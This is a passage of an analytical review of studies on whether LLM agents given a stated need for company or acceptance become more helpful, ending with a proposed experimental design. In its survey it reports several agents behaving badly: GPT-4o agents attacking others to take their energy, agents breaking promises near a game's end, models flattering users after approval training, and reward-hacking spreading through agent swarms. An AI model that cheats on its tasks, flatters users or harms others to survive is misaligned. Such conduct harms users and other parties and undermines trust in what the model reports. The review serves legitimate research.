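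The designer can give such an agent a social need by writing in the prompt that it is lonely, or the program can store a number for how well the agent's need for company is met and describe that level in the prompt. The number may rise and fall like the level in one of Dörner's need tanks, but it isn't a reward in the sense used so far, because the model doesn't change when the number goes up. At most, the agent can see what worked from a record of recent events in the next prompt. It looks for company because the prompt describes it as lonely, and lonely people in human writing look for company.

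Language models are trained on human writing, which contains many examples of kindness. If an agent with a stated need for company shares its food, it may do so because of that need, or it may have shared anyway. Removing the affiliation reward from a Q-learning agent gives a clean comparison because the agent starts without such habits. Deleting the stated need from a language model's prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

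### Loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10

Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023), in *Humanoid Agents*, gave their agents five needs: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each is a number from 0 to 10, and social contact starts at 5. The model, ChatGPT 3.5, runs an agent's day in these steps:

1. It writes a plan for the day, based on a description of the agent, and breaks the plan into quarter-hours.
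2. Every 15 minutes, the agent carries out the next activity.
3. The model judges which needs the activity satisfied. The program adds 1 to those, and each of the others may fall by 1. Social contact falls by about 4 in five hours.
4. Once social contact is at 3 or below, the program puts it into words, from "slightly lonely" at 3 to "extremely lonely" at 0.
5. The model gets this description along with the rest of the plan and decides whether to change the plan.

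An agent that meets nobody should therefore be slightly lonely after about two and a half hours. Agents in the same place can also talk. If the model judges that an agent enjoyed a conversation, the agent's closeness to its partner rises by 1, and otherwise it falls by 1.

To test the needs, the researchers started the day with one need set to zero. Agents in poor health spent 156% more time than usual on their health, and hungry agents spent 35% more time eating. Lonely agents spent only 12% more time socialising, and two of the eight characters socialised less. Wang, Chiu and Chiu point out that agents already spent almost half the day with others, so the loneliness soon wore off.

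The model also classed 47% of activities as social, compared with 24% for human annotators. One activity it wrongly classed as social was checking a shop's inventory. If working alone reduces an agent's loneliness, the agent has little reason to seek company.

The experiments measured how agents spent their time and how conversations affected them, but not whether a lonely agent gave anything up for another. They also had no shared food supply that could run out. Even if the pharmacist agent, John Lin, had given away his medicine, the need for company would have been a doubtful explanation, because his description already said he loves to help people.

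### Later designs

In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (2024), needs guide every choice instead of occasionally changing a plan. The model proposes several activities, estimates how each would affect desires such as hunger and "social connectivity", and picks the one that best satisfies them overall. The researchers measured how human-like the activities were and how dissatisfied the agent remained, so this study also didn't measure whether agents help others when doing so leaves them worse off.

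In *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025) gave agents a need for social belonging that changes with events, such as negative feedback from a group. When the researchers removed the motivation module, which includes this need, the agents' movements matched real travel records from Beijing less well. But the module also includes hunger and fatigue, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of belonging, and it measured where agents go rather than whom they help.

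Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, added social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight people give to others' outcomes. Each agent estimates how satisfied the others are, and the program calculates an angle:

angle = arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction)

The angle is 45° when an agent and its neighbour are equally satisfied, and about 18° when the agent's satisfaction is 6 and its neighbour's is 2. Every agent has a personality with a permitted range of angles. Within that range, the agent chooses the activity that best satisfies its own desires. If the angle drifts outside the range, the program rewords the prompt to steer the agent back.

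A prosocial agent with a miserable neighbour may therefore receive a prompt to consider the neighbour more, so this design fails the definition check. The angle is also an odd measure of concern, because it returns to 45° if the agent's own satisfaction drops to 2 while the neighbour stays miserable.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, September 2026) describes AGIMUD, a set of design principles and a software architecture for simulated worlds that people and emotional agents share. A language model proposes actions, and a formula chooses among them by combining scores for the agent's values, social norms, suspected deception and fairness. None of these is a need for company. The catalogue of actions lists sharing resources as cooperative and hoarding as selfish, and the value score includes a penalty for greedy acts, so an agent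 that shared its resources would be following the designer's labels.

### Help without a need for company

An affiliation design has to produce more help than the same models give without one. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear baseline for this comparison. Five small language models use energy whenever they generate text and earn it back by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another donates energy to it.

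Agents prompted to maximise their own energy never donated. When they were prompted to maximise the group's total, one agent used 29% of its actions for donations. That agent shut down at least once in 40% of runs, but never did so under the selfish goal. It clearly helped others to its own detriment, but the help came from an explicit cooperative goal, and the agents had no affiliation motive.

The help was also not very effective. Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they spent. In a variant where text used energy at the same rate for all models, no model shut down or donated under either goal.

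#### The crowded neighbourhoods

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. An agent gets the highest reward, 1, when its neighbourhood is half full. The reward is 0.9 at 60% full but 0.8 at 40%, so agents prefer slight crowding to slight emptiness. Selfish moves can therefore leave some neighbourhoods too empty, even though every agent would get the full reward if each neighbourhood held 25.

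The researchers tested six models, with and without a message board where agents could post anonymously and like one another's posts:

| Model | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board | Share of best possible total reward, no board | Share of best possible total reward, with board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% | 86% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86% | 86% |
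| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 22.7% | 93% | 94% |
| Deepseek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Deepseek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 53.8% | 63.6% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists", because they put themselves first but respond to social norms on the board. They usually call the others "Altruistic Optimizers", but use "Utilitarian Optimizers" in their conclusion. The first label fits o3-mini poorly, since it made no altruistic moves even with the board, though its selfish moves became less common.

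The sacrifices were small. One Deepseek-R1 agent moved from a neighbourhood where it earned 0.98 to one where it earned 0.96, because the move would raise the agents' total earnings by 1.40. The figures fit a move that gave 25 former neighbours 0.02 more each and 23 new ones 0.04 more each. One step later every neighbourhood was half full and the agent earned 1.00, so an agent concerned only with its own long-term earnings might have made the same move. The "altruistic" category also includes moves in which the mover gave up nothing.

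The agents had no affiliation motive. Likes resemble signals of acceptance, but the prompt gave agents no reason to want them. The prompt also described the collective reward, and its main version included an instruction to consider that reward alongside the agent's own. "Utilitarian" therefore seems the better name for models that increased this collective reward. Because all six models received the same instructions, the differences between them probably reflect their training.

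#### Two agents running out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. They told the agents in the prompt that agents die when their energy runs out and that they can share energy or kill others to take theirs. The prompt included no goal or social need, so this study did not test an affiliation motive either.

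In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. Standing still cost one unit per step, so each unit an agent gave away shortened its life by at least a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials and never attacked, while GPT-4o attacked in 83% and never shared. Two Gemini models attacked in half of their trials, and GPT-4.1 neither shared nor attacked.

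Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, and GPT-4o mini went from never sharing to sharing in half of its trials. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, if a sentence about games can change sharing this much, more sharing after a sentence about loneliness is weak evidence of a social need.

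#### Promises near the end of the game

*Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) came closer to modelling acceptance. Three agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded for ten rounds. In each round, every agent received 15 units of its own resource. A unit was worth 1 point alone, but a set with one unit of each resource was worth 9. If every agent gave five units to each of the other two, each would score 45 points instead of 15. The agents negotiated first and then decided separately whether to keep their promises.

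Each agent also rated its affinity for the others from 1 to 5, based on whether they had kept their promises and what they had given. Higher affinity went with larger exchanges, so being liked was useful. But the study didn't give agents a need to be liked. Their goal was to maximise the value of their own resources, and a high rating by itself added nothing to that value.

Agents broke more promises in the final rounds, and affinity fell. Wang, Zhang and Chen compare this with how people behave when a relationship is about to end. But they had told the agents in the prompt that betrayal had historically been more common near the end of the game, and had listed strategic betrayal as an option. The agents may have worked out for themselves that reputation was losing its value, or simply followed the hint.

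### Flattery learned from approval

None of these agents learned from an affiliation reward during the simulation, but developers commonly train the underlying models on human approval. People compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This resembles the approval reward that Byrnes describes, except that the approval comes from actual ratings instead of the learner's own estimate. The training also partly rewards help explicitly, since developers often ask raters to judge how helpful an answer is.

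A model can earn approval by solving someone's problem or by telling them they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

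Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering advice about a conflict became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated that advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. A reward for acceptance would have favoured the flattery, even though it left the other person in the conflict worse off.

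### Catching a teammate's bad habits

Acceptance among agents can also spread bad conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

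Vaid's experiments used no affiliation reward. It is unclear how much acceptance of the cheat mattered, because rejecting it did little to stop others from copying it. The example alone may have been enough. A need for acceptance could make the copying worse by giving agents another reason to fit in, but the experiments did not test this.

Language-model agents have conformed in other studies too. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, gave agents various cooperative and competitive drives and found that they tended to adopt the values of whoever seemed successful. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, unfair policies reduced helpful behaviour, and the decline in norms spread through the agents' social networks. Conformity can presumably spread helpful behaviour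 too, so a group of helpful agents is weak evidence that each one has a need that leads it to help.

### Separating the need from the model's habits

An experimenter has to check that a stated need affects an agent's behavior at all before asking whether it causes help. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents failed from the outset to show their assigned values in nearly half of cases. A model's existing tendencies may also limit a prompt's effect. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) suggests, as one explanation for its results, that language-model players are prosocial in ways that an assigned social orientation can't fully override.

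Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, found that models' own measured social preferences shifted with the wording and order of the questions. They conclude that assigning an orientation is useful because models can work out which choices fit it, even if they have no stable preferences of their own. A stated need for company might work the same way, with the model writing what it expects a lonely character to do.

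A good place to test this would be the Energy Society under its selfish goal, where donations were absent and any increase would be easy to see. The agents' descriptions should say nothing about kindness or the group's welfare. The experimenter would then compare several prompts:

| Prompt | Donations if an unmet social need causes them |
| --- | --- |
| No social need | Near zero |
| Need for acceptance, unmet | Higher |
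| Need for acceptance, fully met | Near zero |
| Unmet need for something unrelated, such as quiet | Near zero |
| Unmet need for acceptance under an invented name | Higher |

In the last version, the prompt could say that an agent's "zib" is low and rises when another agent sends it a certain symbol, without mentioning loneliness or friendship. If agents donated when they were "lonely" but not when they were low on zib, they would probably be drawing on what the model had learned about lonely people. If they donated in both cases, the need itself would be a more plausible cause.

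The other agents would have to decide for themselves when to send the symbol, since a rule that rewarded donors would build helping back into the design. For the substitution check, the experimenter could add an agent that sends the symbol to everyone. The final round of the exchange game offers another test, because a good reputation can no longer bring in resources. An agent that values being liked for its own sake would still have a reason to keep its promises in that round, provided the prompt didn't hint at betrayal.

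The experimenter would need to repeat all this with several models, because models differ so much in how much they share without any social need. Six trials per condition would not be enough, because distinguishing a donation rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 trials per condition by the usual statistical standards.
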